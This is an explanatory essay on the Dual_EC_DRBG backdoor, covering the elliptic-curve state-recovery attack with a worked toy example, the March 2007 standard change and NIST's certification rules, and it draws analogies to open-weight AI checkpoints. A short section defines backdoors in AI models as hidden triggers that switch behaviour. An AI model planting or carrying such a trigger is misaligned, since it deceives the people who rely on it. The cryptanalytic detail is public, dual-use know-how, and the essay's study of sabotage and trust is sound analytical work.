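# Dual_EC_DRBG, RSA's BSAFE default, and trust in open AI models

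## What are a random number generator, a standard and a default, and what are their counterparts in AI?

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is an algorithm that computes random-looking numbers for encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied it, as John Kelsey of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) confirmed in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015). NIST and two other standards bodies, ANSI and ISO, adopted it in the mid-2000s, and RSA Security made it the default in BSAFE, a library of encryption code that other firms built into their products. The algorithm uses two fixed constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that makes its output predictable. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately engineered this weakness. NIST (2013) then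 advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. That December Joseph Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported a $10 million contract between the NSA and RSA. In a statement that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier quotes in *NSA Spying*, RSA denied that it had contracted to build in a generator it knew to be flawed.

### From seed to output

Encryption methods are mostly public, so a message's secrecy depends on the key, a number that an outsider must not be able to guess. If an outsider can work out how a computer generated the key, even a strong cipher won't protect the message. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) separate secret random numbers, such as keys, from public ones called nonces, which a program uses once and may send in the open. One generator often produces both kinds, so an eavesdropper can see some of its output. Their companion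 website, *Dual EC DRBG* (2015), explains that an attacker who can predict the secret numbers can decrypt messages and forge authenticated ones.

Computers can collect a little physical randomness, from thermal noise or from small variations in how long a hard drive takes to find data, but programs need far more. A pseudorandom number generator makes up the difference by stretching a short random input, the seed, into a long sequence. NIST's current standard, Barker and Kelsey's *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (2015), calls this a "deterministic random bit generator", the DRBG in Dual EC's full name. "Deterministic" means that the same inputs always give the same outputs. All the unpredictability has to come from the seed, so the standard requires users to keep it secret.

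Between requests the generator holds a value called its internal state. The seed fixes the first state, s₀. At each step the generator applies one function, f, to move to a new state, and a second function, g, to turn that state into output:

sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁) and rᵢ = g(sᵢ)

A toy generator shows how outputs can become predictable. Its state is a four-digit number. Each step multiplies the state by 37, adds 11, keeps the last four digits as the new state, and outputs the first two of those digits. From a seed of 1234, the states are 5669, 9764 and 1279, and the outputs are 56, 97 and 12. Because the rules are public, anyone who learns that the state was 5669 can compute 97, 12 and every later output. An eavesdropper who sees only the outputs needs three of them to work out the state. The first leaves a hundred possible states, the second leaves two, and the third leaves one.

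A real generator has to block that second route. Its state is far too large to try every value (Dual EC's smallest version holds 256 bits, about 10⁷⁷ possibilities), and g must be a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If someone has a secret way to recover the state from the output, the generator gives no protection against that person, though it may still protect against everyone else. Dual EC's constants make such a secret way possible, using the mathematics of elliptic curves.

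Generators can limit the damage from a leaked state. Reseeding mixes in fresh randomness, so the old state is no longer enough to compute later numbers. Barker and Kelsey call this kind of assurance "prediction resistance". "Backtracking resistance" protects the numbers generated before the leak.

A sequence can look random and still be predictable. The digits of pi pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, yet anyone who recognises them can continue the sequence. Testing a generator's output can reveal a poor design, but it cannot establish that nobody knows a shortcut for predicting that output.

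### From designer to user

Few people who depend on a generator help choose it. A designer publishes an algorithm, and other cryptographers look for faults. A standards body selects some algorithms and specifies them in detail. Programmers implement the specification, usually in a cryptographic library such as OpenSSL, Microsoft's SChannel or BSAFE, and a laboratory may test the code. A manufacturer then builds the library into a web server or firewall and sells that product to someone who has probably never heard of the generator.

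Programmers could, in principle, read the research and pick a generator themselves, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of time, so most rely on standards. They add that the generators developers quietly invent on their own usually turn out to be unsafe once outsiders examine them. Deferring to a standard is therefore sensible, but it means that a fault introduced early in the chain reaches people who never had a chance to judge it. *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem*, a page on the same website, treats the whole process from design to deployment as a broader target than any single generator. Kelsey's slides on the affair, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, closed with the question "Transitive trust?" The buyer trusts the manufacturer, who trusts the library, whose programmers trust NIST, which in this case trusted the NSA.

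NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes cryptographic standards for federal agencies outside national security. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes it as also the de facto international source of such standards. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is a non-profit organisation. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental body whose members were ANSI and the national institutes of 163 other countries when Bernstein and colleagues wrote. NIST's standards are free, but ANSI and ISO charge for theirs, at prices Bernstein and colleagues think are high enough to hinder public evaluation.

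A standard is a document, so someone still has to check that software follows it. The United States does this through FIPS 140 validation. Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140 sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting. Accredited independent laboratories test each module, and a programme that NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the results and issues a certificate. The programme has validated over 5,000 modules. Federal agencies may rely only on validated modules to protect sensitive information, so companies that want to sell to them have a strong reason to follow NIST's standards closely.

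One certificate can cover a lot of software. For example, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) has a current entry for the Go Cryptographic Module, a library used by the Go programming language's standard toolkit and by other applications written in Go. A developer who uses the module also gets its random number generator.

The certificate attests that a module conforms to the standard. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, FIPS 140 contains no requirements about a module's supply chain, and the programme does not assess a supplier's reliability, reputation or ownership; buyers have to weigh those themselves. Conformity testing also does not assess whether the standard itself is sound, so if a standard prescribes an unsafe constant, code that uses it still conforms.

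A default is the choice a product makes for users who make none. RSA told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, that its supported BSAFE libraries used Dual EC by default, though most also offered other generators that customers could switch to. Switching would not have caused compatibility problems. Two computers must agree on a cipher before they can communicate, but as Barker and Kelsey note, they can use different random number generators. Many customers who stayed with Dual EC had presumably never looked at the setting.

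### Saboteur, attacker, victim, defender

In *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) name four roles in the sabotage of a system. The saboteur puts a weakness into a system, and the attacker later exploits it. The victim uses the weakened system. The defender is responsible for finding or preventing weaknesses.

Dual EC is their first example. The saboteur is whoever generated the constants, allegedly the NSA. The attacker is anyone who uses the secret behind those constants against, say, an encrypted web connection. The victims are the users of any software that relies on the generator, including BSAFE. They cast NIST as the defender, which is a little awkward because NIST also published the standard through which the weakness spread.

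The saboteur and the attacker need not be the same party, or even know of each other. Schneier and colleagues illustrate this with a version of OpenSSL that shipped with Debian, a widely used form of the Linux operating system, between September 2006 and May 2008. A maintainer had removed lines of code because his debugging tools flagged them as probable errors. The change cut the randomness feeding the generator to 15 bits, or 32,768 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In their scheme, "saboteur" describes a role regardless of intent, so the maintainer is the saboteur even though he seems to have acted by accident and had no connection with those who later exploited the flaw.

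They also compare weaknesses by what each would offer a saboteur. One measure is control, the power to limit who can exploit the weakness even after it becomes public. Dual EC scores high because an outsider who knows all about the weakness would still have to solve a very hard mathematical problem to find the secret number. The Debian flaw scores low because anybody could use it once it was public. Another measure is precision. A change to one person's software can single out that person, whereas a weakness in a mandatory standard affects everyone who follows it, including people the saboteur has no interest in.

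### Weights, checkpoints and training data

The AI models now in wide use are neural networks, large calculations whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A model may have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Training begins with weights that are largely random. A program repeatedly runs batches of examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during or at the end of training, which others can run or train further.

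An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. The developer can still keep the training data and training code private. Someone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and inspect every number in it without knowing how training produced those numbers. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular job, usually on a much smaller set of examples. The fine-tuned model keeps much of what the original weights encode.

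Training randomness and the data pipeline matter as much as the weights that training produces. Training randomness covers the random choices in the process, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The data pipeline consists of the sources of those examples and the steps of collecting text or images, filtering them, removing duplicates and deciding how much of each kind to include. Some pipelines also use material written by other models.

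The word "seed" means almost the same thing in AI training as in cryptography, since training software normally draws its random choices from a pseudorandom number generator. But a cryptographic seed has to stay secret, while researchers often record or publish a training seed so that others can try to repeat the run.

The other counterparts are looser. A checkpoint is like a cryptographic library because many developers build on it but did not make it. Its weights, like Dual EC's constants, are numbers that users accept from a supplier, although Dual EC has two constants in a short published formula and a model has billions of weights with no such formula to explain them. In AI, a default is the model a tool loads when the user doesn't specify one or, more loosely, the checkpoint most developers in a field start from.

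### Backdoor, bug and bias

A backdoor is a hidden way to control or read a system that someone put there on purpose and that whoever holds its key can use. For Dual EC, the key would be the secret number behind the constants. In research on AI models, the counterpart of the key is usually a trigger, a feature of the input that switches the model to a different behaviour. Secrecy is part of the definition. IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard with 64-bit keys. In the 1970s the NSA pressed for 48 bits, and the parties settled on 56. Schneier and colleagues say this weakened the cipher, but not surreptitiously, because anyone could see the length of the key.

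A bug is a mistake. The Debian flaw did as much harm as some backdoors might, but it was unintentional and had no secret key.

Bias means different things in random number generation and AI. A random number generator is biased if some values come up more often than others, as with a loaded die. Dual EC had this fault, which Kelsey lists separately from the possible backdoor. He describes the bias as slight, though it broke NIST's own requirements, and its danger to keys as theoretical, whereas a backdoor would be a practical and very important weakness. In AI, bias usually means that a model treats some groups or subjects systematically differently from others. This can be unintentional. For example, a speech recogniser trained mostly on one accent will tend to make more errors with others. No key is involved, and anyone can measure the gap by comparing results across accents. A developer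 could also skew a model on purpose. If the skew applied to everyone's use of the model, with no trigger or key, it would be deliberate but not a backdoor in the strict sense.

These can be hard to tell apart in practice, because they differ partly in intent. Schneier and colleagues list plausible deniability among the qualities a saboteur would want. If someone had planned the Debian flaw, they note, it could still have passed for the honest work of an engineer without cryptographic training, and the code would have looked the same.

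## How could whoever chose Dual EC's constants predict its output?

Dual EC's two constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve, and the generator works by multiplying each of them by its secret state. One multiplication updates the state and the other produces the output:

sᵢ = x(sᵢ₋₁P) and rᵢ = x(sᵢQ)

Here x(…) is the first coordinate of a point. On P-256, the smallest of the standard's three curves, it is a 256-bit number. The generator drops the top 16 bits of rᵢ and returns the other 240, which make 30 bytes. If a program asks for more, the generator repeats both steps until it has enough. NIST's *SP 800-90* (2007), the revised edition of the standard, allows an implementation to return fewer bits per step, but NIST recommended the maximum for performance. Bernstein and colleagues describe Dual EC as thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

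### Why multiplying a point is easy and undoing it is hard

Here, an elliptic curve is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, meaning that each result is divided by p and only the remainder is kept. A fixed rule for adding any two points on the curve gives another point on the curve. Adding k copies of a point P gives the multiple kP.

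Multiplying is quick because one can keep doubling. Computing 1,000P takes 14 steps instead of 999 additions. Nine doublings give 2P, 4P, 8P and so on up to 512P, and five additions combine the ones that sum to 1,000P. *Description of Dual EC*, a page on Bernstein and colleagues' Project Bullrun website, explains that the work grows with the number of digits in k. Even a 256-bit k needs only a few hundred operations.

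Finding k from P and kP, which mathematicians call the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, is much harder. Multiples of P jump around the curve in no visible order, so a wrong guess doesn't show whether k is higher or lower. The best attacks that NIST knew of in 2007 needed about 2¹²⁸ steps on P-256, far more than any computer could perform.

That estimate may be out of date. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged an immediate move to newer kinds of cryptography, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some systems in use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. He bases this mainly on the agency's advice that organisations look out for curves other than P-384 and P-521. Two days later, int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) noted that no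 public paper explained what had happened to P-256. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passes on a rumour that an attack now takes the equivalent of 2⁸⁵ steps. He estimates the energy would cost around $100 million, with rough estimates from $10 million to $1 billion.

If the rumour is right, a rich enough outsider could compute the secret behind Dual EC's P-256 constants. They would only have to do this once, because everyone who uses the standard constants on that curve has the same P and Q. Whoever chose the constants could have known the secret from the start, without doing this computation.

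### From one output to the next state

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed this out in a short talk at the CRYPTO conference in August 2007. Others had noticed it earlier without drawing public attention to it. As Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, explain, the curve has a prime number of points, which means that P must be some multiple of Q. So there is always a number d for which P = dQ. (Their slides call it e.)

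Suppose an eavesdropper knows d and sees the whole of r₁, perhaps because a program sent it openly as a nonce. That number is the first coordinate of the point s₁Q, and the curve's equation gives the second. The eavesdropper then multiplies the point by d:

d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P, and x(s₁P) = s₂

The result, s₂, is the generator's next state. With it, the eavesdropper can run the public algorithm to compute the later output, including any secret keys.

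The same formulas work on a curve small enough to check by hand. The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 has 19 points, counting a "zero" point. Let P be (5, 1) and let Q be 7P, which is (0, 6). Then d is 11, because 11 × 7 = 77, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. If the state is 3, the output is x(3Q) = 6 and the next state is x(3P) = 10. An eavesdropper who sees the 6 finds the point (6, 3), multiplies it by 11 and gets (10, 6), which reveals the new state, 10. The next output must be x(10Q) = 16. The point (6, 14) also has first coordinate 6, but it leads to the same state, so either point works. Anyone could find d = 11 by trial on a curve this small, but P-256 is far too large for that.

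The eavesdropper who knows d can compute s₂ directly from the output, without getting from r₁ back to s₁, which NIST had argued nobody could do without solving the discrete logarithm problem for that curve.

The real algorithm drops 16 bits of the point's first coordinate, so the eavesdropper tries all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values for them. The eavesdropper can rule out about half immediately, because x³ − 3x + b has to be a perfect square modulo p for a point with first coordinate x to exist. Each of the remaining 32,000 or so gives a candidate for the next state. The eavesdropper runs the generator from each candidate and keeps the one that matches the next few bytes of real output.

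Shumow and Ferguson tested this on P-256. They did not know d for the official Q, so they replaced Q with a point whose secret they had chosen. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output (a full block plus two bytes of the next) were enough to identify the state. A wrong candidate should occasionally pass a two-byte comparison by chance, but each extra byte makes that 256 times less likely.

The eavesdropper can keep predicting output until the generator is next reseeded. The standard allowed up to 2³² blocks between reseedings, or about 129 gigabytes of output on P-256. The time the search would take against a real product depended on how much output the product exposed and in what order.

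Shumow and Ferguson suggested two remedies. One was to drop about half the bits of each output instead of 16, which on P-256 would leave an attacker about 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try. The other was to generate a new random Q for each instance of the generator.

### Why the constants cannot settle who knows d

Shumow and Ferguson added that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. They did not know how the designers had chosen Q, so they could not tell whether the designers knew d. Schneier was blunter that November, writing in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". His claim went further than the mathematics, which showed that a key existed but not that anyone held it.

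P is the curve's standard base point, so suspicion falls on Q. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) quotes Kelsey as saying that both points came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA". A designer who wanted the key could pick a secret number e, set Q = eP, and quickly calculate d from e, as Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* explains. A designer could instead avoid having the key by picking a random point on the curve directly, without learning which multiple of P it was.

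Both methods can produce any point on the curve, and with a random e they produce each one equally often. Neither Q's coordinates nor the generator's output shows which method the designer used. Emails released in 2014 suggest it was the first, but even proof of that would not show whether the designer kept the secret or destroyed it.

Someone who holds d could prove it by publishing the number, which anyone could check with a single multiplication, but nobody has done so. There is no equivalent way to prove that one does not have d. After Schneier's criticism appeared, NIST wrote to him that it was keeping Dual EC in the standard because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, in a letter quoted by Bernstein and colleagues. This was a weak reason, because an intelligence agency that had d would be unlikely to say so, and NIST would have had no evidence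 in either case. Even if an outsider computed d today, we would still not know who had it in 2007.

The designers could have removed the doubt by publishing an arbitrary string as a seed, putting it through a hash function (a public calculation that scrambles its input unpredictably) and turning the result into the point Q. Anyone could then have rerun the calculation to check Q. The designers could not have steered the hash towards a multiple they already knew, so they would have had to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find d, like everyone else.

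NIST's standard included such a procedure for implementers who wanted to use their own points. They had to derive P and Q from separate seeds with a specified hash function, and their software had to repeat the derivation before each new instance of the generator and halt if the points didn't match. Yet the standard gave no seed for the official Q and did not explain where it came from. It still recommended the official points, "to avoid using potentially weak points", and required them in any product that needed FIPS 140-2 certification, so an implementer who distrusted Q could replace it only by giving up certification. According to Kelsey, whom Project Bullrun quotes, nobody is known to have done so.

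A recent discovery about P-256 itself shows how a repeatable derivation can help resolve suspicions about a constant. The constant b in the curve's equation does come from a published seed, but the NSA supplied that seed without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it got a curve with a weakness only it knew about. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number function started from the computer's clock. For P-256 the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reran the calculation to check it and estimated that the NSA had at most about 2³⁰ seeds to choose from, far fewer than the 2⁷⁰ assumed in the best-known hypothetical attack of this sort.

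This removes that suspicion about the curve, but not about Q, which has no published seed to trace. A seed for Q would have been more reassuring than the curve's, even if the NSA had chosen it freely, because trying many seeds can turn up a weak curve but helps very little in finding d. Each new seed gives a new point whose d the designer doesn't know. Other kinds of constants leave a designer more freedom, so a published procedure isn't always as convincing as it would have been for Q.

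### The extra step of March 2007

Barker and Kelsey published the first edition of the standard in June 2006 and a revision in March 2007. The revision added one step to Dual EC that made the backdoor considerably more useful.

The step matters because of an option called additional input. Each time a program requests random numbers, it can supply some extra data, such as the time or a counter, to stir into the state. The generator hashes the data to get a number h and combines it with the state by an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which compares two numbers bit by bit and puts a 1 wherever they differ. In the 2006 version, if a program had requested one block and then asked for another, the next state was:

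s₂ = x((s₁ ⊕ h)P)

An eavesdropper who used d on the first block would still learn s₁P, but they would now need (s₁ ⊕ h)P and would have no obvious way to get it, even if they knew h exactly. If the generator had used ordinary addition, they could have computed hP and added it to s₁P. XOR differs from addition wherever both numbers have a 1 in the same place, and the eavesdropper can't correct for that without knowing s₁. So a program that supplied additional input with every request, and asked for no more than 30 bytes at a time, was largely safe from the backdoor. Longer requests were still vulnerable, because the generator added the input only at the start of each request, and a second block followed from the first in the usual way.

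In the 2007 version, the generator updates the state once more at the end of every request, before any new input arrives:

s₂ = x(s₁P), then s₃ = x((s₂ ⊕ h)P)

An eavesdropper who has s₁P can now read off s₂ as an ordinary number, combine it with h and keep predicting output. They still have to know or guess h, so unpredictable additional input continues to protect later output. A timestamp or counter gives much less protection, because an eavesdropper may be able to try the plausible values.

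NIST's stated reason for the extra update was backtracking resistance, which protects earlier output from someone who steals the current state. In the 2006 version, the number left in memory after a request was the one that had produced the latest block, so a thief could recompute that block, though none before it. The extra update closes this small gap. The revised standard still described backtracking resistance as "inherent in the algorithm", although, according to its list of changes, the new step would provide it.

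Bernstein and colleagues argue that NIST could have closed the gap more simply by reordering the generator's steps. It would produce its output, mix in the additional input, and then update the state. The thief would find only the new state in memory, and one-block requests would take two point multiplications instead of three. This order would also have kept the backdoor blocked wherever the 2006 version blocked it, because the additional input would still be mixed in before the update.

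Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* leaves open whether anyone made the change for the sake of the backdoor. It suggests that the NSA's original design had no additional input, that NIST added this input to match the other generators without knowing about the backdoor, and that the NSA then persuaded NIST to revise the standard. The sequence of events also fits an innocent explanation, since an extra update would have looked like an obvious repair to a real but minor flaw to someone who knew nothing about d. NIST had listed the new step in an appendix, but the cryptographer Tanja Lange noticed the change only in January 2014, almost seven years later.

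## How did Dual EC get into the standards and stay there?

Dual EC went through three standards projects, at ANSI, ISO and NIST, which overlapped in time and shared much of their text. The oldest began in 1998, when X9, the US standards committee for financial services, started work under ANSI on X9.82, a standard for random number generation. Kelsey recalls that the project made very little progress at first and eventually became mainly a US government effort, with NIST and the NSA doing most of the work and CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency, helping. Dual EC entered the draft in 2003.

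### From ISO to NIST, 2003 to 2006

ISO had spent years on its own standard, which did not include Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues report that 19 of the 24 countries that voted on the 2003 draft approved it. Members sent more than 150 comments, mostly small corrections such as changing "Any secure hash" to "Any secure hash function". Only the United States objected to the whole document. Its national body wrote that the draft lacked depth and attached a 153-page replacement, already in ISO's format.

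The replacement was an early version of X9.82 that included Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later published for all three curves. The US conceded in its comment that X9.82 was unfinished and that ANSI had not approved it, but ISO accepted the replacement and published the result as ISO 18031:2005. Bernstein and colleagues call this a "rather blunt takeover". However, the replacement covered random number generation in general, so the comment alone doesn't show that anyone sent it for the sake of Dual EC.

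NIST held a public workshop on random number generation in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of Entrust, a security company, presented Dual EC. In his slides, he justified its slowness by promising "increased assurance". NIST got ANSI's permission to post the June 2004 draft of X9.82 online for the workshop and took it down afterwards.

Few universities belong to ANSI, because membership is expensive, and only national standards bodies can join ISO. Kostyuk and Landau argue that by starting with ANSI and ISO, the NSA skilfully avoided the academic cryptographers who scrutinise NIST proposals. It is less clear that the NSA chose this route for that purpose than that the route had this effect. X9 had begun its project five years before Dual EC entered the draft, and Kostyuk and Landau themselves say that NIST often built on other bodies' work.

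NIST's version, SP 800-90, reused most of the X9 text. NIST published a draft on 16 December 2005, allowed six and a half weeks for comments, and issued the standard in June 2006 with Dual EC as one of four generators. X9 approved its final version in 2007.

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes reviews of the affair by outside experts. One of the experts, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought the move from X9 to NIST was part of the problem. He wrote that committees like X9 work by compromise and will often accept a proposal with a single determined backer if it "seems harmless". In his view, NIST was supposed to use its own judgment but took too much of X9's text for granted.

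### Kelsey's question about Q

On 27 October 2004 Kelsey, who was working on X9.82 for NIST, emailed Johnson to ask whether he knew where Q came from. Johnson answered 25 minutes later that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". That private key would be the backdoor key.

Johnson also said the designers could instead have generated Q "like a(nother) canonical G", where G is the curve's standard base point. This would have made the key much harder for them to know. But "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it", he added.

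Kelsey forwarded the exchange to a NIST colleague the same day. "I didn't catch why this was significant then," he wrote in 2014, when the emails became public. The exchange is the most telling document in the NIST files because it shows that the NSA had considered and rejected a safer way of making Q two years before NIST published the standard, and had told at least one participant to keep quiet about it.

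### Certicom's patent and Ferguson's report

By then, or very soon afterwards, two other members of the X9 group, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, had worked out the backdoor. Certicom was a Canadian company that held many patents on elliptic-curve cryptography. On 21 January 2005 it filed a provisional US patent application covering the use of the backdoor and ways to prevent it. According to the application, "standardizers or implementers" might hold the key to the backdoor.

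Certicom presented this partly as a feature. Key escrow gives a trusted party a spare means of decrypting messages, for instance so that police with a warrant can read them. Certicom noted in the application that web encryption suited this purpose, because the two computers begin by exchanging random values in the open. It also described ways to remove the escrow key, including dropping about half of each output and deriving Q from a hash of an arbitrary string, much as Johnson's "canonical" alternative would have done.

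US patent applications that might affect national security go to defence agencies, which can ask for a secrecy order. The patent office sent Certicom's application to the Department of Defense in spring 2005, and Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA, part of that department, knew of the backdoor by April 2005. In February 2006 the department recommended against secrecy. The World Intellectual Property Organization published the full international application that July, a month after NIST issued the standard.

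The lack of a secrecy order is slight evidence against a plot, because an agency guarding a backdoor could have used an order to legally suppress a description of it. But an order might have alerted Certicom that the idea was valuable. The NSA did recommend against secrecy for a later application, but this is weak evidence either way because the recommendation came in April 2007, nine months after publication.

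Hardly anyone noticed the patent until Lange described it in a talk in December 2013. A few days later, Brown wrote that he had tried to make the possibility of the attack public, "at first quietly: with a patent", and with a remark in a March 2006 paper. He had expected publicity to make X9 and NIST withdraw the default points. Apparently neither he nor Vanstone reported the attack to X9 directly.

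Niels Ferguson raised a concern about Dual EC's points in 2005, two years before his public talk with Shumow. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices with those points to qualify for FIPS validation, and that it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own. Kelsey wrote in his slides that the threat "didn't seem like a real threat" to the group. He also called a new, verifiably random pair of points the "obvious choice", but at least one vendor had already implemented the original pair.

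That was a weak reason to keep recommending them, because new points would not have stopped any existing device from working. As Bernstein and colleagues point out, NIST could have recommended a new Q and still let devices with the old one qualify for certificates.

### Two papers on bias

The standard's editors also heard about Dual EC's other flaw, its slightly uneven output. Roughly half of the 65,536 ways to fill in an output's 16 missing bits give a point on the curve. The exact number varies between outputs, typically by about 128 either way, which makes some outputs about 0.4% more likely than average and others less likely. Anyone can count these points without knowing the secret number.

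In his workshop slides, Johnson had acknowledged some bias in Dual EC's output and suggested ways to handle it. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sent NIST a paper showing that the bias was stronger than the slides had indicated. He called the practical impact "modest" but thought a generator based on number theory should not have such flaws, since its supposed advantage was assurance. That May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved his attack and declared Dual EC insecure.

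The natural repair was to drop more bits. Dropping 128 bits would have cut the typical variation from 0.4% to about one part in 2⁶⁴ and closed the backdoor. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko wrote before anyone had publicised the backdoor, and even with this repair they saw "no reasons to use this generator".

NIST published the standard in June with the bias intact. According to Felten, the NSA had said the repair wasn't needed, and NIST believed it. He suggests the NSA may have argued against the repair because of its effect on the backdoor. Another possible explanation is that the flaw had little practical effect, but that is a poor excuse, since dropping more bits would only have slowed Dual EC, which was already very slow.

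Gjøsteen's paper missed the official deadline of 1 February, but NIST still had time to consider it. NIST acted on a comment that Matt Campagna of Pitney Bowes sent on 3 February and on one from Johnson dated 31 March, and it was still editing the text in May.

### The validation rule

NIST responded to Ferguson's warning with an appendix that let users generate their own points. But certified products had to use the listed points, so companies couldn't sell the safe version to federal agencies, the buyers who most needed a standard generator.

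The rule was already in the June 2004 draft of X9.82, and nobody changed it when the editors later added the appendix on alternative points. This may have been an oversight, since an editor could have missed that the old rule undid the new option. A laboratory tests a deterministic generator by comparing its output with known answers, which is simpler if every product uses the same constants. But NIST's testing instructions followed the rule and covered only the listed points.

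OpenSSL's developers found the standard unclear, so they asked their accredited test laboratory whether they had any discretion over the points P and Q. The laboratory said they had to use the listed points. A reader quotes the developers' account in a comment on a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on his blog, Cryptography Engineering.

The minutes of the Visiting Committee's expert panel record that the NSA's original points were "required" for validation. Some of the reviewers missed the importance of this. Felten criticised NIST for making the points "the default" and for not explaining why someone might want others, which makes it sound as if vendors had been free to choose.

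The fullest defence of the NSA comes from Richard George, technical director of its defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, from 2003 to 2011. In a May 2014 talk quoted by Bernstein and colleagues, he said he had told the standard's authors that "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly, it's really slow". He wanted it in the standard so that the NSA could use it. He had added that "you can let anybody else put any parameters in that they want", as long as the agency's own parameters stayed in.

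Some of George's account matches other evidence. NIST told the expert panel that the Department of Defense was already using the algorithm as originally specified, and Kelsey's account of 2005 includes the same request for validation. But the NSA's stated need did not require the validation rule. NIST could have certified the NSA's devices with the NSA's points and other devices with their makers' own points. Instead, any company that wanted a certificate had to use the NSA's points, although George described the choice as open.

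It isn't clear who insisted on the rule. The NSA may have wanted it, or NIST may have kept it out of habit. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA about it. George's prediction that nobody else would use Dual EC was wrong. NIST later counted more than 50 validated modules that implemented it, though it noted that a module can contain an algorithm its users never run.

### From the 2007 talk to the 2012 edition

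Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007 and Schneier's article that November finally brought the backdoor to wide attention. Schneier told readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances, and guessed that most implementers wouldn't bother to generate new constants. He couldn't understand why the NSA had pushed so hard for the algorithm, which he wrote "makes no sense as a trap door" because it was "public, and rather obvious."

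Barker replied for NIST on 28 November that there was no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. Her letter survives in two versions with slightly different wording. In the one Felten quotes, she wrote that NIST had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time". NIST did not withdraw Dual EC before the leaks, and the January 2012 edition of the standard still contained it.

Schneier's objection that an obvious backdoor would be useless assumed that people who heard about the backdoor would stop using the algorithm. Bernstein and colleagues write that by the end of 2007 the research community considered Dual EC "dead and gone", and that the biggest surprise of 2013 was finding it in dozens of commercial libraries on NIST's validation list. The list was public, but few researchers had a reason to look up an algorithm they thought nobody used. Programmers working from the standard would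 have found no warning in it.

### Why the warnings did not change the standard

Few people at NIST could judge Dual EC for themselves. NIST had contributed two of the other generators, both based on symmetric cryptography, and its staff concentrated on those. Felten says nobody at NIST was an expert in elliptic curves at the time.

In an internal draft of X9.82, probably from 2004, Kelsey left a note in the chapter on choosing a generator saying "here's the limit of my competence" and asking for help from "Don or Dan or one of the NSA guys". The draft later recommends Dual EC to designers of very conservative systems, because its security would depend on one well-studied problem. Kelsey wrote beneath that advice, "I'm really blowing smoke here." The people he asked for help included NSA staff, and the NSA had supplied the algorithm he was trying to assess.

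US law encouraged this reliance. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave NIST responsibility for federal computer standards but directed it to draw on the NSA for "technical advice and assistance", a provision that Kostyuk and Landau think gave the NSA significant control. NIST still didn't have to follow the NSA's advice. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft executive on the expert panel, found no sign that NIST had used its authority to question whether the NSA's request justified including the algorithm. Kelsey's 2015 slides list the dependence on NSA expertise among the causes of the failure, along with an insular editing committee that "ignored or minimized" outside feedback and included a "champion" for Dual EC.

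Readers of the standard couldn't take the NSA's role into account, because the title page named only Barker and Kelsey. Bernstein and colleagues know of no document published at the time that identified the NSA as the source of Dual EC. Kelsey says the acknowledgements listed the NSA co-authors, which made it hard to tell how much they had contributed. A cryptographer who saw an unexplained constant might reasonably have assumed that NIST staff had generated it.

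Different people also knew different parts of the problem. Johnson knew that the NSA had rejected a safer Q but could not say so publicly. Brown and Vanstone understood the attack and described it in a patent, where few cryptographers would look. Gjøsteen, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko found the bias without knowing that fixing it would close a backdoor.

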